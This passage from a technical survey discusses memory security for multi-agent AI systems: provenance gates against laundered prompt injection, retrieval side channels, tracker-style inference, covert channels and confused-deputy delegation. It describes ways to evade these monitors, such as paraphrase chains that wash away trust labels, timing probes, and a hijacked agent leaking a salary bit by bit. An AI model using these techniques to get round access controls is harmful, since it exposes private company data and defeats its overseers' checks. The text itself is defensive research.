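PPMF finds the relevant memories using the identifiers the call cites. If the call cites none, PPMF matches its targets, such as an account or a web address, against the stored metadata. When several memories match, PPMF judges the call by the least trusted one. A confirmed memory about another customer therefore can't authorise an action suggested in an outsider's email.

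If the finance agent tried to send the customer a letter confirming 90-day terms, PPMF would block the letter until a user approved it. But in the original example, the harm was that the agent read the claim and sent no reminder. PPMF doesn't prevent harmful omissions like this, because reading requires only external authority and an agent that does nothing makes no tool call for PPMF to check.

### How well PPMF worked

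The researchers used six small language models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to write consolidated memories, and added memories from a 70-billion-parameter model. Each test first exposed an agent to outside content and later gave it a task in which the resulting memory might lead to an unauthorised action. The legitimate cases were high-risk actions that a user had confirmed. The table gives the results for synthetic cases (30 attacks and 12 legitimate actions) and for a web sandbox in which an attack counted only if it changed something on a server (20 attacks and 5 legitimate actions):

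| Defence | Synthetic: attacks that succeeded | Synthetic: legitimate actions completed | Web: attacks that succeeded | Web: legitimate actions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Content filter | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Prompt-injection filter | 93.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PPMF's gate without stored provenance | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Full PPMF | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

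The prompt-injection filter made no difference here because consolidation had removed the phrases it detects. In larger tests, PPMF also stopped all 629 attacks derived from AgentDojo runs and all attacks from 1,824 malicious web pages.

These perfect scores are largely due to the design of the test. The gate checks for a recorded confirmation, which every legitimate action had and no attack did. The results are good evidence that the software applies its rule correctly and that filters reading the text can't replace the rule. They are weaker evidence of how often a real company would have accurate metadata.

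When provenance was removed from 20% of records, no attack succeeded, but PPMF completed only 81.4% of legitimate actions because it treats missing information as untrusted. False metadata was more dangerous than missing metadata. With 10% of confirmations forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and with 10% of risky actions mislabelled as read-only, 11.2% did. Poor retrieval also blocked legitimate actions. With 20 distracting memories in each case and only the top 10 results retrieved, the search often missed the confirmed memory, so PPMF completed 79.4% of legitimate actions.

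The average delay was 0.147 milliseconds per case, far less than a call to a language model takes. The greater burden is on users, who must confirm every high-risk action. The study didn't measure whether they tire of confirming and start to approve everything.

Xu and colleagues focused on single agents and say that their evaluation doesn't fully cover memory shared between tenants or authority passed from one agent to another. In a shared store, someone would have to decide whether a confirmation given to the support agent also counts when the finance agent acts on the same memory.

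### MemLineage and the chain of derivation

PPMF requires a record of which observations support a claim. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) focuses on this step, recording which memories went into each new one. The writer signs each entry with a cryptographic key, so changing a label in the database invalidates the signature. An append-only log keeps evidence of every write and deletion.

A signature alone doesn't prevent laundering. When the support agent summarises the customer's email and signs the summary, the signature proves that the agent wrote it but doesn't show what the agent had read.

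MemLineage therefore gives each link from a parent $p$ to a new record $c$ a weight $w(p,c)$ between 0 and 1, an estimate of how much the parent influenced the record. It encodes trust as a number from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), so higher means riskier. The new record takes the riskiest label among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p}\ \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \theta] \cdot \text{trust}(p)$$

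The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. If the email has trust value 3 and every link from it to the latest summary is above the threshold, the summary also has trust value 3, no matter how many times the content was rewritten in between. A gate then refuses sensitive actions that rely on a record with that value, but agents can still read the record to answer ordinary questions.

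The simplest way to set the weights is to give a weight of 1 to everything that was in the agent's context when it wrote the record. Alternatively, a second language model can judge each parent's influence, or software can estimate it from the attention values inside the agent's model if the operator runs that model itself. The first method covers everything in the context but restricts too much, as a single label for a whole session does. The other two restrict less, but only if their estimates are right.

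### How well MemLineage worked

The main test compared three defences in scripted scenarios without a live model:

| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered writer plants a memory | succeeds | fails | fails |
| Attacker's text enters through a permitted write | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| Agent summarises untrusted text and signs the summary | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

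Each cell in the table shows the result of one fixed check of the mechanism, not a rate over many trials. MemLineage also used the simplest weighting here, so the table doesn't show how well a judging model would do.

The tests with live models were small. In a workflow where an agent summarised an outside document and later used only the summary, GPT-5.3-codex took the sensitive action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. The 95% confidence interval for the rate with MemLineage extends up to 16%. GPT-5.4-mini took the action in 2 of 10 trials without the defence and in none of 10 with it. GPT-5.2 did not take it in any condition.

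Writing a signed record took about 0.2 milliseconds, and checking eight retrieved records took about 0.7 milliseconds. If a language model assigns the weights, every write needs an extra model call, which would take far longer than the cryptography.

Ouyang and Hou also looked for the points where the defence breaks. When no parent has a weight above the threshold, MemLineage labels the new record trusted. PPMF treats missing information in the opposite way. The researchers found three routes to this result:

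- The agent saves a summary without listing the untrusted parent, and the system hasn't recorded what the agent retrieved before writing. The summary then has no ancestor.
- The untrusted parent is on the list, but the judge gives it too little weight. With a threshold of 0.3, a weight of 0.2 let the attack through, while 0.5 stopped it.
- The text goes through a long chain of paraphrases, and the judge becomes less certain at each step.

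For the third case, they assumed that the judge starts at 0.9 and multiplies its estimate by 0.7 at every rewriting. With a threshold of 0.3, the label has the following fate:

| Rewriting | Weight of the link | Label after this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.90 | external |
| 2nd | 0.63 | external |
| 3rd | 0.44 | external |
| 4th | 0.31 | external |
| 5th | 0.22 | trusted |

An operator who tested only one rewriting would conclude that a threshold of 0.3 is safe. A store that condenses its contents weekly could reach the fifth rewriting in just over a month.

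Stricter settings close these gaps. The system can refuse any sensitive action based on a record without parents, count every listed untrusted parent regardless of weight, or lower the threshold for long chains. The first setting also blocked one of four harmless workflows, in which the user had directly saved an instruction to send an email. The instruction was new, so its record had no parents.

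A system can sometimes allow more actions without guessing which material influenced the agent. Ouyang and Hou compared two rules on 13 legitimate actions for which the agent had both trusted and untrusted material in its context. A rule that treated the whole context as untrusted allowed none of them. A second rule checked the source of each sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment, and could substitute a value from a trusted bill. It allowed 9 of the 13 and blocked the attacker's value every time. However, the benchmark specified which sources the system could trust, and a company would have to set up that information for its own invoices, contacts and files.

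PPMF and MemLineage both deal with trust rather than secrecy, and Ouyang and Hou explicitly leave the disclosure of private memories out of scope, so neither test shows that the support agent would be unable to read the Friday summary. The same family tree could also list permitted readers, but the missing-parent fault would then expose the billing fact instead of authorising an action.

### Enforced labels and displayed labels

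A system can also show the label to the model and let the model decide. In *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, a talk for a conference on agents, Argha reports that warning an agent that another agent had written the stored context, and that the context might be out of date, reduced one class of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3% in controlled testing. The abstract doesn't give the models, sample size or method, and it states that some classes of attack remain unmitigated.

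The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent’s memory is a software supply chain* (2026) repeats the figures and calls the result a large improvement but "a terrible security boundary". That seems right if the figures are accurate. A warning that fails one time in three is useful against stale notes, but an attacker can keep trying until it fails.

One PPMF test also removed the gate and put readable information about the source into the memory text. On synthetic cases with Qwen2.5-3B, attacks on this variant succeeded 96.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% for ordinary summaries. With Llama3-8B, the rate was 100% for both. The variant stopped every attack in the set built from AgentDojo runs, but the researchers attribute this to how they converted the data.

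Another check infers a memory's source from its wording. A strict version blocked every legitimate action in the AgentDojo runs, while a permissive one let 98.4% of attacks through. The wording of a laundered memory no longer contains the information this check needs.

A displayed label keeps the billing fact secret no better than a rule in the prompt does, because the fact is already in the support agent's context window when the agent reads "finance only".

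### When no one can trace a sentence

All these systems assume that someone can tell which inputs shaped a new record. This is easy for a copied sentence, but there may be no clear answer for a paraphrase of forty notes, because a note can influence the emphasis or the choice of topic without contributing any words. The planning agent might write that support should "be patient with this customer" only because of the billing note.

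A summary can also contain material that was not in any of its inputs. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a model from a separate training run to its final Astra model very rarely invented instructions when summarising its own history. No change in behaviour was observed in the case described.

A memory can be false even when its record of origin is correct. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), an agent repeatedly rewrote its own store with no attacker present, and the share of false records reached 99%. After the start, the agent had written every false record itself, in good faith, from what it had read. If the first records count as trusted, label propagation marks every record derived from them as trusted too. It prevents a record from being trusted more than its sources, but it doesn't check whether the record or its sources are true.

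When the influence of each input is unclear, the safe choice is to treat everything in the model's context as a source. This makes the summary too restricted, but the company can reduce the problem by controlling what goes into the context. The planning agent could start a separate model call for each reader, with only the records that reader may see, instead of writing one summary from everything the agent itself may read. The call for the support agent would include the delivery calendar and the customer's email but not the billing note. The resulting summary couldn't paraphrase the note, so no one would have to trace its sentences back to their sources.

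This requires one call per reader, so three in the example and perhaps dozens in a large company, although agents with the same permissions can share a summary. The calls must also be separate, because a shared conversation history or an earlier mixed summary would reintroduce the billing fact. Support would still not learn why the delivery is late. If it needs to know, someone in finance has to decide what to share, and ordinary code could then copy one approved field, such as "deliveries on hold until Thursday", into the shared store.

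## What can an agent learn without receiving a forbidden record?

Even if no summary repeats the billing note, the support agent may learn that the note exists if a search returns fewer results than usual, an error message reads "forbidden" instead of "not found", or an answer takes slightly longer. The agent can also infer restricted information by combining facts it is allowed to read. A filter that checks records one at a time misses all of this, because no forbidden record leaves the store.

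### Noninterference

Noninterference rules out hints of this kind in a system's behaviour. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined it for systems in which several users issue commands. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does with certain commands affects what the second group sees. For a group $G$, a set of commands $A$ and any user $u$ in the second group, this means

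$$\text{out}_u(w) = \text{out}_u(P_{G,A}(w))$$

Here $w$ is any sequence of commands, and $\text{out}_u(w)$ is what $u$ sees after $w$. $P_{G,A}(w)$ is $w$ without the commands in $A$ that members of $G$ issued.

In the example company, $G$ contains the finance agent, and $A$ contains the commands that write records with finance scope. If we replay everything the three agents did this week except the command that saved the billing note, the support agent must see exactly what it saw the first time.

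With a memory store, it is often easier to compare two stores than two histories. Let $M \sim_a M'$ mean that stores $M$ and $M'$ agree on every record that agent $a$ may see. The requirement is then

$$M \sim_a M' \implies O_a(M, q) = O_a(M', q)$$

for every query $q$, where $O_a$ is everything the agent observes. This includes the records, their order and number, any error message and, in the strictest version, the response time. The two-store form is closer to a later relative of the 1982 definition called observational determinism. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, describe it as the requirement that a system appear deterministic to a user without clearance.

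### A scope-sound answer that leaks

Suppose the support agent asks for the $k = 3$ records closest to its query, and the firewall uses post-filtering, so it removes forbidden records after the search has chosen its top three. Compare two stores that differ only in the billing note:

| Rank | Store with the billing note | Store without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer's email about the late order | Customer's email about the late order |
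| 2 | Billing note (finance only) | Request for morning delivery |
| 3 | Request for morning delivery | Warehouse notice |
| After the filter | 2 results | 3 results |

Both answers are scope-sound because the support agent may read every record it receives. They differ because the billing note took the warehouse notice's place in the top three and was then filtered out. The two stores contain the same records that the agent may read, so this difference shows that scope soundness doesn't imply noninterference.

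If an agent requests the top three records and receives fewer, but knows that the store holds at least three it may read, it can infer that a hidden record ranked in the top three. The ranking depends on meaning, so the wording of the query also suggests what the hidden record is about. A gap in the results for "disputed invoices" reveals much of what the record says, far more than a gap in the results for "late orders" would.

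Pre-filtering closes this leak. The search runs only on the records that support may read, which are the same in both stores, so it returns the same three records. This holds for any $k$ and any query, provided that the search uses only the query and the permitted records. A program that post-filters but keeps fetching until it has three permitted records also returns the same list, but it takes longer when many hidden records rank near the top, and it returns a short list again if it reaches its limit.

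A forbidden record can affect an agent's search results even when the filter withholds it. HNSW, a common search technique, uses an index that links each record to similar ones, so adding a forbidden record can change the links between permitted records. Because the search is approximate, it might then find a different set of permitted records. An exact search over only the permitted records avoids this, as does a separate index for each scope.

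Keyword search has a similar weakness because it usually gives rare words more weight. A simple version of the weight is

$$\ln\frac{N}{n}$$

for a word that occurs in $n$ of the store's $N$ records. Suppose the word "insolvency" occurs in 2 of 1,000 records, both open to support. Its weight is about 6.2. If finance now saves 18 notes containing the word, the weight falls to about 3.9. The order of support's results may change although none of its own records did. To prevent this, the search has to count words separately for each scope, which takes more storage and more work on every write.

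### Errors and rejected writes

Goguen and Meseguer consider a file that didn't exist at first. If a user must not notice anything that others do with it, the system must always tell that user that the file doesn't exist. By the same reasoning, a firewall should answer the support agent's request for the billing note with the same reply it gives for an identifier that nobody has used. MemClaw's repaired handler answers "not found" in both cases.

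Returning the same error for forbidden and nonexistent records makes honest mistakes harder to diagnose. A developer who sees the error can't tell whether they forgot to grant a permission or mistyped an identifier. The firewall can record the real reason in a log that only administrators may read, but one of them then has to look it up.

Writes can reveal hidden records too:

| What the agent observes | What it can infer | Remedy | Cost |
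|---|---|---|---|
| An "already exists" error when it chooses an identifier | A hidden record has that identifier | The store generates long random identifiers | Developers can't choose meaningful names |
| Its two new records get numbers 1041 and 1043 | Somebody else saved a record in between | Random identifiers | Records no longer sort by age |
| The store rejects its new record as a duplicate | A hidden record says nearly the same thing | The duplicate check covers only records the agent may read | More duplicates across scopes |
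| The store reports that it is full | How much the other agents have saved | A separate quota for each fleet | Unused space in one fleet can't help another |

The duplicate check could reveal what a forbidden record says because it compares meaning. If a check like MemClaw's covers records outside the writer's scope, an agent could try to save "the customer disputes the March invoice" and learn from the rejection that somebody had already written it. A read filter wouldn't prevent this because the agent never reads the record.

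### Response times and caches

Identical error messages can still arrive at different times. If a handler looks up a record before checking permission, it answers slightly sooner when the record doesn't exist than when the record exists but the agent isn't allowed to read it.

Random variation in response times hides the difference only from an agent that asks a few times. If each response time varies with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the two cases differ by $d$ on average, the difference stands out by three standard errors after

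$$n = 2\left(\frac{3\sigma}{d}\right)^2$$

requests of each kind. With $\sigma$ = 10 milliseconds and $d$ = 1 millisecond, that is 1,800 requests of each kind. An agent that makes 100 requests a second would need 36 seconds in total. A limit on the number of requests slows this down but also slows down legitimate work.

A better remedy is to check permission before the lookup, so that both cases take the same path. Where that isn't possible, the firewall can hold back every answer until a fixed time has passed. If most searches take 40 milliseconds and the slowest take 200, every search then takes 200. If a search runs past this deadline, the firewall must either answer late, which reveals something, or return an empty answer, which causes a miss.

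The firewall can delay an answer but can't speed one up. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, builds this kind of limit into the theory of enforcement by distinguishing actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

Caches create larger timing differences. Suppose the memory service keeps the embeddings of recent queries, so that a repeated query takes 20 milliseconds instead of 80. If finance has just searched for a customer's insolvency and support sends the same query, the fast answer reveals that somebody in the company asked about it, even if the filter worked perfectly on the results. A separate cache for each fleet prevents this, but the service then has to compute the same embedding several times.

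Model providers cache prompts to avoid processing the same text twice. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) used response times to detect caches shared between users at seven providers. They didn't test agent memory, where timing differences might be larger or smaller depending on what the service caches.

### What stored embeddings reveal

A developer might give an agent the embedding of a record whose text the agent is not allowed to read, because an embedding looks like a meaningless list of numbers. For example, a program that groups customers by topic could export the embeddings of all the customer notes without the notes themselves.

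In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained a model to turn embeddings back into text. It exactly recovered 92% of inputs that were 32 tokens long, or roughly one or two sentences. It also recovered full names from a set of clinical notes. They tested embedding models, not an agent's memory store, but the stores use the same kind of model, and the billing note is about 32 tokens long. The result probably overstates the risk for long records, because their embeddings have to fit more detail into the same number of values.

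It is safest to give an embedding, and anything computed from it, the same scope as its text. If a search returns no records but still reports a similarity score of 0.93 for one that the filter removed, the agent learns that a hidden record closely fits the query.

### Inference from permitted answers

All the leaks so far come from the system's behaviour, and a careful designer can remove many of them. Another kind remains even if the system behaves perfectly. Suppose the planning agent may ask for payroll totals to estimate the cost of overtime, but not for anyone's salary. It makes two requests:

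| Permitted request | People | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Total salaries of the dispatch team | 8 | 410,000 |
| Total salaries of the dispatch team, excluding the team leader | 7 | 325,000 |

Ana is the team leader, so her salary is 410,000 − 325,000 = 85,000. Each answer is a total over several people, and neither contains her record.

Noninterference doesn't help here if the policy lets planning see both totals. Two stores with the same totals also have the same difference between those totals, so the condition holds even though planning can still subtract one total from the other to get the salary. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly exclude this problem from their approach.

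Statisticians faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (1983), Denning and Schlorer described a department with one female professor, whose salary can be found by subtracting the total for the men from the total for all professors. They judged each defence by its security, how much useful information it withholds, and the resources it requires.

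#### Limits on queries

A rule that refuses totals over groups of fewer than five people wouldn't protect Ana, because it would permit both requests about her team. Very large groups are also a problem, because subtracting the total for everyone but Ana from the total for the whole company gives the same answer. A database of $n$ people with a minimum group size of $k$ therefore also has to refuse totals over groups larger than $n - k$.

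Even both limits together usually fail. Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker* (1979), proved this with an identity. Let $q(C)$ be the total for a group $C$ that is too small to ask about, and let $T$ be any group of moderate size. Then

$$q(C) = q(C \text{ or } T) + q(C \text{ or not } T) - q(\text{everyone})$$

The first two totals on the right include each member of $C$ twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the total for everyone leaves the total for $C$. If the limits forbid querying the total for everyone, an agent can add the totals for $T$ and for everyone outside $T$ to get it.

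The paper's example is a college with 12 people and $k = 2$, where Dodd is the only female professor of computer science and $T$ is the men. The three totals are \$119,000, \$90,000 and \$194,000. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives Dodd's salary, \$15,000. The database would have rejected a query about her alone.

The identity always works when $T$ contains between $2k$ and $n - 2k$ people. Such a group can exist only if $k$ is at most $n/4$. To rule out such a group in a company of 200, the firewall would have to refuse every group of fewer than 51 people, which would make the totals nearly useless for planning overtime. Denning and colleagues show that even the absence of such a group doesn't guarantee security.

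A milder control permits a table, such as salary by department and job title, only if its average cell contains at least $k$ people. Denning and Schlorer apply it with $k = 10$ to 165 records with four attributes, which have 4, 5, 8 and 2 possible values, and it permits 8 of the 16 possible tables. Some risk remains in the permitted tables. In data from 27 real databases, they found an identification risk of about 1% when the average cell held 17 people.

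#### Noise

The firewall can instead add a random error to every total. With a standard deviation of 10,000, the error is about 2% of the dispatch team's payroll, which planning can tolerate. The difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{2} \times 10{,}000 \approx 14{,}100$$

so planning learns only that Ana probably earns somewhere between 57,000 and 113,000.

If the firewall adds a new random error to each answer, an agent can repeat both questions and average the results. After 100 repetitions, the standard deviation falls to about 1,400. The firewall therefore has to give the same answer to the same question, even when the agent rewords it. It must also keep the totals reasonably consistent, or planning will find that the department totals don't add up to the company total. No amount of noise gives both exact totals and full protection. *Optimal Disclosure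 Limitation Strategy in Statistical Databases* treats the amount as a balance between legitimate access and the risk of disclosure.

#### Query histories

A third defence is for the firewall to remember what it has already answered. After giving planning the total of 410,000, it would refuse to give the total without Ana. *Secure Databases* (1979) points out that ordinary access control can't do this because it keeps no history of what it has given out. The same problem arises with agents. *FragFuse* (Rao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that access control which checks each request alone can miss a purpose spread over several requests.

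For totals, the firewall can treat past answers as a set of equations and check whether a new one would determine somebody's salary. This check takes more computation as the number of people and past answers grows. If the firewall keeps a separate history for each agent, planning and support could ask one question each and combine the answers to work out a salary. But if it keeps one history for the whole company, it may have to refuse a question from planning because of what it already told support.

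It is usually simpler for finance to decide in advance which totals to publish, such as one payroll figure per department each month. Finance can check this short, fixed list for subtractions like the one that exposes Ana. The planning agent can't ask new questions, but it may not need to when estimating overtime.

None of these defences works well for memories in ordinary language. If the support agent reads in one company-wide record that deliveries stop only when finance puts an account on hold, and in another that deliveries to this customer have stopped, it can conclude that the account is on hold. There is no total to make less precise and no group to enlarge, and nobody can write equations for everything a set of notes implies. The company can only restrict one of the two records or accept that the support agent will know about the hold.

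### Why a filter can't enforce noninterference exactly

One might hope for a better firewall that watches everything an agent sees and stops any leak, including one through the number of results. In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, showed that a large class of mechanisms can't enforce a rule against information flow exactly. The class includes reference monitors and firewalls that work by observing a program's steps and intervening before a forbidden one. The argument has three premises:

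1. The monitor judges each run of the system by that run alone. It doesn't know what the system would have done with different data.
2. The monitor can't see the future. When it stops a run, it must do so because of the steps taken so far, whatever might have followed. Together with the first premise, this means that it can enforce only safety properties, which state that some bad thing never happens and whose violation shows up after finitely many steps. "The support agent never receives a finance record" is a safety property.
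3. Noninterference compares runs. Whether two search results are acceptable depends on whether the agent would also have received two if the billing note hadn't existed.

McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, proved that rules of this comparative kind can't be tests on single runs. A small case shows why. Suppose a system holds a secret that is either 0 or 1 and then outputs either 0 or 1:

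| Run | Secret | Output | Possible in system A | Possible in system B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |

In system A, both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so A is secure under McLean's kind of rule. System B always outputs the secret. But B's runs, 1 and 4, are also runs of A, so a monitor that lets A work normally must accept everything B does. Clarkson and Schneider therefore express such rules as conditions on whole sets of runs, which they call hyperproperties.

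A monitor of this kind therefore can't enforce noninterference without also refusing some harmless behaviour. It can still prevent the leak because, as Schneider notes, a monitor can enforce a stricter safety property that implies there are no forbidden flows. The practical question is how much harmless behaviour the stricter rule forbids.

The rule "never read a record outside the agent's scope while computing its answer" is a safety property, and pre-filtering follows it. The rule also forbids a search that reads the billing note, ranks it 50th and returns the same three records as before. For search, few operators would mind this restriction, except where pre-filtering is slow.

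The loss of useful work is much greater for agents that write. A monitor could block the planning agent from saving anything company-wide after it has read a finance record. Schneider gives a similar example, a rule that bars a program from sending messages once it has read a file. The monitor's rule would block the summary that mentioned the disputed invoice, but it would also block a delivery schedule that the agent would have written the same way without reading the note.

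Comparing runs also shows that refusing more requests can reveal more information, even though an extra refusal never breaks a safety property such as scope soundness. Suppose a cautious administrator blocks the support agent from a customer's delivery calendar whenever finance has put the account on hold. The new rule delivers fewer records than the old one, but each refusal now reveals that the account is on hold.

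### Designs that handle several runs

Schneider's result applies to mechanisms that monitor only the current run, so it may not apply to a design that uses more than that run. Secure multi-execution, which Devriese and Piessens introduced in 2010, runs the same program once for each level of secrecy. Each run gets only the inputs allowed at its level, with harmless default values in place of the rest. The system releases each output only from the run for that output's level.

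The separate model calls suggested earlier for the Friday summary are a simple form of this idea. This design works without detecting leaks, which a monitor has to do. If the program's outputs for support never depended on finance's data, running it this way leaves them unchanged.

The main drawback is the extra computation, since the whole program runs once for each audience. Actions in the outside world need extra care so that, for example, three runs don't send the same customer three emails. The runs can still affect one another's timing if they share a processor or cache.

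Clarkson and Schneider show that two runs are enough to expose a violation of observational determinism, so an operator can also test for leaks by comparing runs. The operator sets up two copies of a test store that differ only in some invented finance notes, and sends both the same requests with the support agent's key. Any difference in the returned records, their order, their number or the error messages is a leak. Response times vary by chance, so the operator has to compare many of them.

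This would catch the missing third result, which a test that counts only forbidden records would score as a success. But a thousand matching pairs of answers don't prove that the next pair will match. The test works best on the store itself, because a language model often words its replies differently even with identical memories. A test on replies therefore has to compare how often each kind of reply occurs.

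### Lampson's confinement problem

So far, nobody has deliberately helped the support agent learn about the billing note. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a program written to leak information. A customer runs somebody else's program on private data, which the program must read to do its job. The customer wants to be sure that the program can't pass anything to its owner.

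Blocking files and messages doesn't stop every leak. Lampson pointed out that one program could signal to another by locking and unlocking a file. The second program tries to open the file and reads a 1 or a 0 from each success or failure. The first program could also signal by varying how heavily it uses the machine, which changes how fast the second one runs. Lampson called these covert channels because nobody designed them to carry information. A covert channel uses the same by-products as a side channel, but a sender varies them on purpose. Mullins describes how designers can look for covert channels by requiring noninterference, or a related property, in a system's specification.

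In the example company, the sender could be a finance agent that follows instructions hidden in a customer's email. It is allowed to read payroll data and save harmless company-wide records. Each second, it could send one bit by saving a record to signal a 1 or saving nothing to signal a 0. A salary below 131,072 takes 17 bits, so sending Ana's salary would take 17 seconds. All the writes reaching the firewall would be permitted and have harmless contents.

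Lampson's strictest remedy is total isolation, in which the confined program can't call any other program. An agent that shares a memory store can't be isolated this way. A less drastic remedy is to take control of the signal away from the sender. For example, the store could publish company-wide records once an hour, in alphabetical order. If the agent could then signal only by saving a record or not, the same 17 bits would take 17 hours. However, a genuine notice that deliveries have stopped could be an hour late.

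Slowing a channel down protects a long document much better than a short secret such as a salary or a password. It also doesn't control what a permitted message contains. Lampson's example was a program's bill for its services, in which the amounts or the layout could encode the customer's data. The ordinary sentences a finance agent writes for other agents leave far more room to encode data than a bill does.

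## Where does information go after a permitted read?

The finance agent doesn't need a covert channel to pass on the billing note. It may read the note, and it may write ordinary sentences to other agents. The firewall's decision ends when the note enters the finance agent's context window, and from there the text can leave by several routes:

| Route | Example | Does the memory firewall check it? |
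|---|---|---|
| Message to another agent | Finance tells support why the account is on hold | no |
| Tool call | Finance pastes the note into an outside credit-check service | no |
| Log | The agent's program records its reasoning, including the note | no |
| File | Finance writes a report and saves it to a common folder | no |
| Final answer | Finance quotes the note to whoever gave it the task | no |
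| New memory | Finance saves a summary with company-wide scope | yes |

*Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) argues that an operator should assess privacy risk by examining the channels an observer can see as well as the memory store.

### The confused deputy

Suppose a customer asks why an order is late. The support agent searches the store, and the firewall withholds the billing note. The support agent then tries a colleague:

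1. Support sends finance a message asking why this customer's order is late.
2. Finance searches the store under its own identity.
3. The firewall delivers the billing note, because finance may read it.
4. Finance replies that the account is on hold over the March invoice.
5. Support repeats this to the customer.

The firewall made one decision about the note in this exchange, in step 3, and it was correct. Like MemClaw's fetch handler, the finance agent acted as a confused deputy, a term Hardy introduced in 1988. A programmer could fix the handler by adding a comparison, but a language model chooses what goes into the finance agent's reply.

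This failure can occur even if no one has bad intentions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that it depends on the receiving agent treating a request as sanctioned, and that developers don't generally train models to question the authority behind an instruction. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) reports that three of four widely used multi-agent frameworks ship with no limits on delegated authority, and that the fourth has only partial limits.

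### Permissions common to both agents

The firewall can prevent step 3 if it knows that finance is searching on support's behalf. It then allows only what both agents may read:

$$P_{\text{delegated}} = P_{\text{support}} \cap P_{\text{finance}}$$

| Record | Support may read | Finance may read | Finance may read for support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing note | no | yes | no |
| Delivery calendar | yes | yes | yes |
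| Customer's email | yes | no | no |
| Payment history | no | yes | no |

Finance now finds only the delivery calendar, so it can say when the order will arrive but not why it is late.

The rule also blocks legitimate work. Suppose the support agent asks the finance agent whether a customer has paid for a returned item, so that it can promise a refund. The finance agent needs the payment history to answer, but the rule withholds it. Agents often delegate a task because the other agent may read something they may not, so a strict intersection blocks many of the most useful requests. The company can add exceptions, for example by letting the finance agent answer this question with only a yes or no. Each exception is a decision to release information, and somebody in finance should make it in advance, because otherwise the model would decide case by case.

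The rule also has two technical requirements. The original requester's identity has to reach the firewall by a route that the finance agent's model can't alter, and the finance agent has to start the task with an empty context. If it read the billing note earlier for its own work and the text is still in its context, it can answer support without reading the note again, so the firewall receives no read request that it could refuse.

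### Grants that can only shrink

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, built a monitor that checks outgoing actions too. Each agent works under a grant that lists its holder, the purpose of the task, the kinds of data it may carry ($L$), the operations it may perform ($O$), the destinations it may send data to ($S$), how many more times it may delegate ($d$), and whether somebody has revoked it. An agent can pass on a grant $G_c$ derived from its own grant $G_p$ only if

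$$L_c \subseteq L_p,\quad O_c \subseteq O_p,\quad S_c \subseteq S_p,\quad d_c < d_p$$

and the new purpose falls within the old one. Revoking a grant also disables every grant derived from it, so a helper can't carry on after somebody cancels the task it was working on.

In the paper's example, an agent summarises a confidential contract and delegates the formatting to a second agent. A clause planted in the contract instructs the second agent to send the contract's terms to an outside address. The second agent's grant lists only the reply to the user as a destination, so the monitor blocks the transmission regardless of the model's output.

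In the company, support's grant doesn't cover finance records, so any grant that support passes to finance can't cover them either. This works only if finance has to use the grant that came with the request. If finance can use its own broader grant instead, it becomes a confused deputy again.

The researchers ran five office workflows with the model Qwen2.5-7B, which could negotiate with other agents and try again after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in 9 with it. All 45 harmless runs finished with the monitor on. A model this small may be easier to mislead than the ones companies deploy, but that affects the result without the monitor more than the result with it, because the monitor doesn't rely on the model's judgement.

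All nine remaining leaks came from the code review workflow, where the agent's legitimate task was to post a comment that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues show that a monitor that ignores content cannot prevent such leaks while still allowing the task. The agent, purpose, data label and destination are the same whether the comment is harmless or contains the secret, so a monitor that permits the harmless comment also permits the leak.

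Support's reply to the customer is one such destination. A filter can check the reply's content, but only crudely. In a related test, a filter that blocked every output containing the protected data stopped all the leaks, but agents completed only 20% of the legitimate tasks, because most of those tasks required sending that data to someone who should have it.

The monitor also enforces whatever the first grant contains. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside address to that grant, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded.

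### How much agents tell each other

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how often agents pass on more than they should, using 1,000 invented scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate administration. Five models attempted each scenario, once as a single agent and once as a pair in which a coordinator gave work to a second agent. This produced 4,979 usable records of complete runs, called traces.

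Each scenario came with a list of sensitive fields, typically 29, of which the task needed about 3. A leak meant that any other field appeared in a channel, either word for word or in paraphrase:

| Channel | Traces with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final output, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Any of these three channels, two agents | 68.9% |

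The agent pairs leaked less in their final answers than single agents did, but they leaked more overall because they had more places to leak. In 41.7% of traces, the final output was clean but a message or a shared memory contained something it shouldn't have, so an auditor who read only the final outputs would have missed these leaks.

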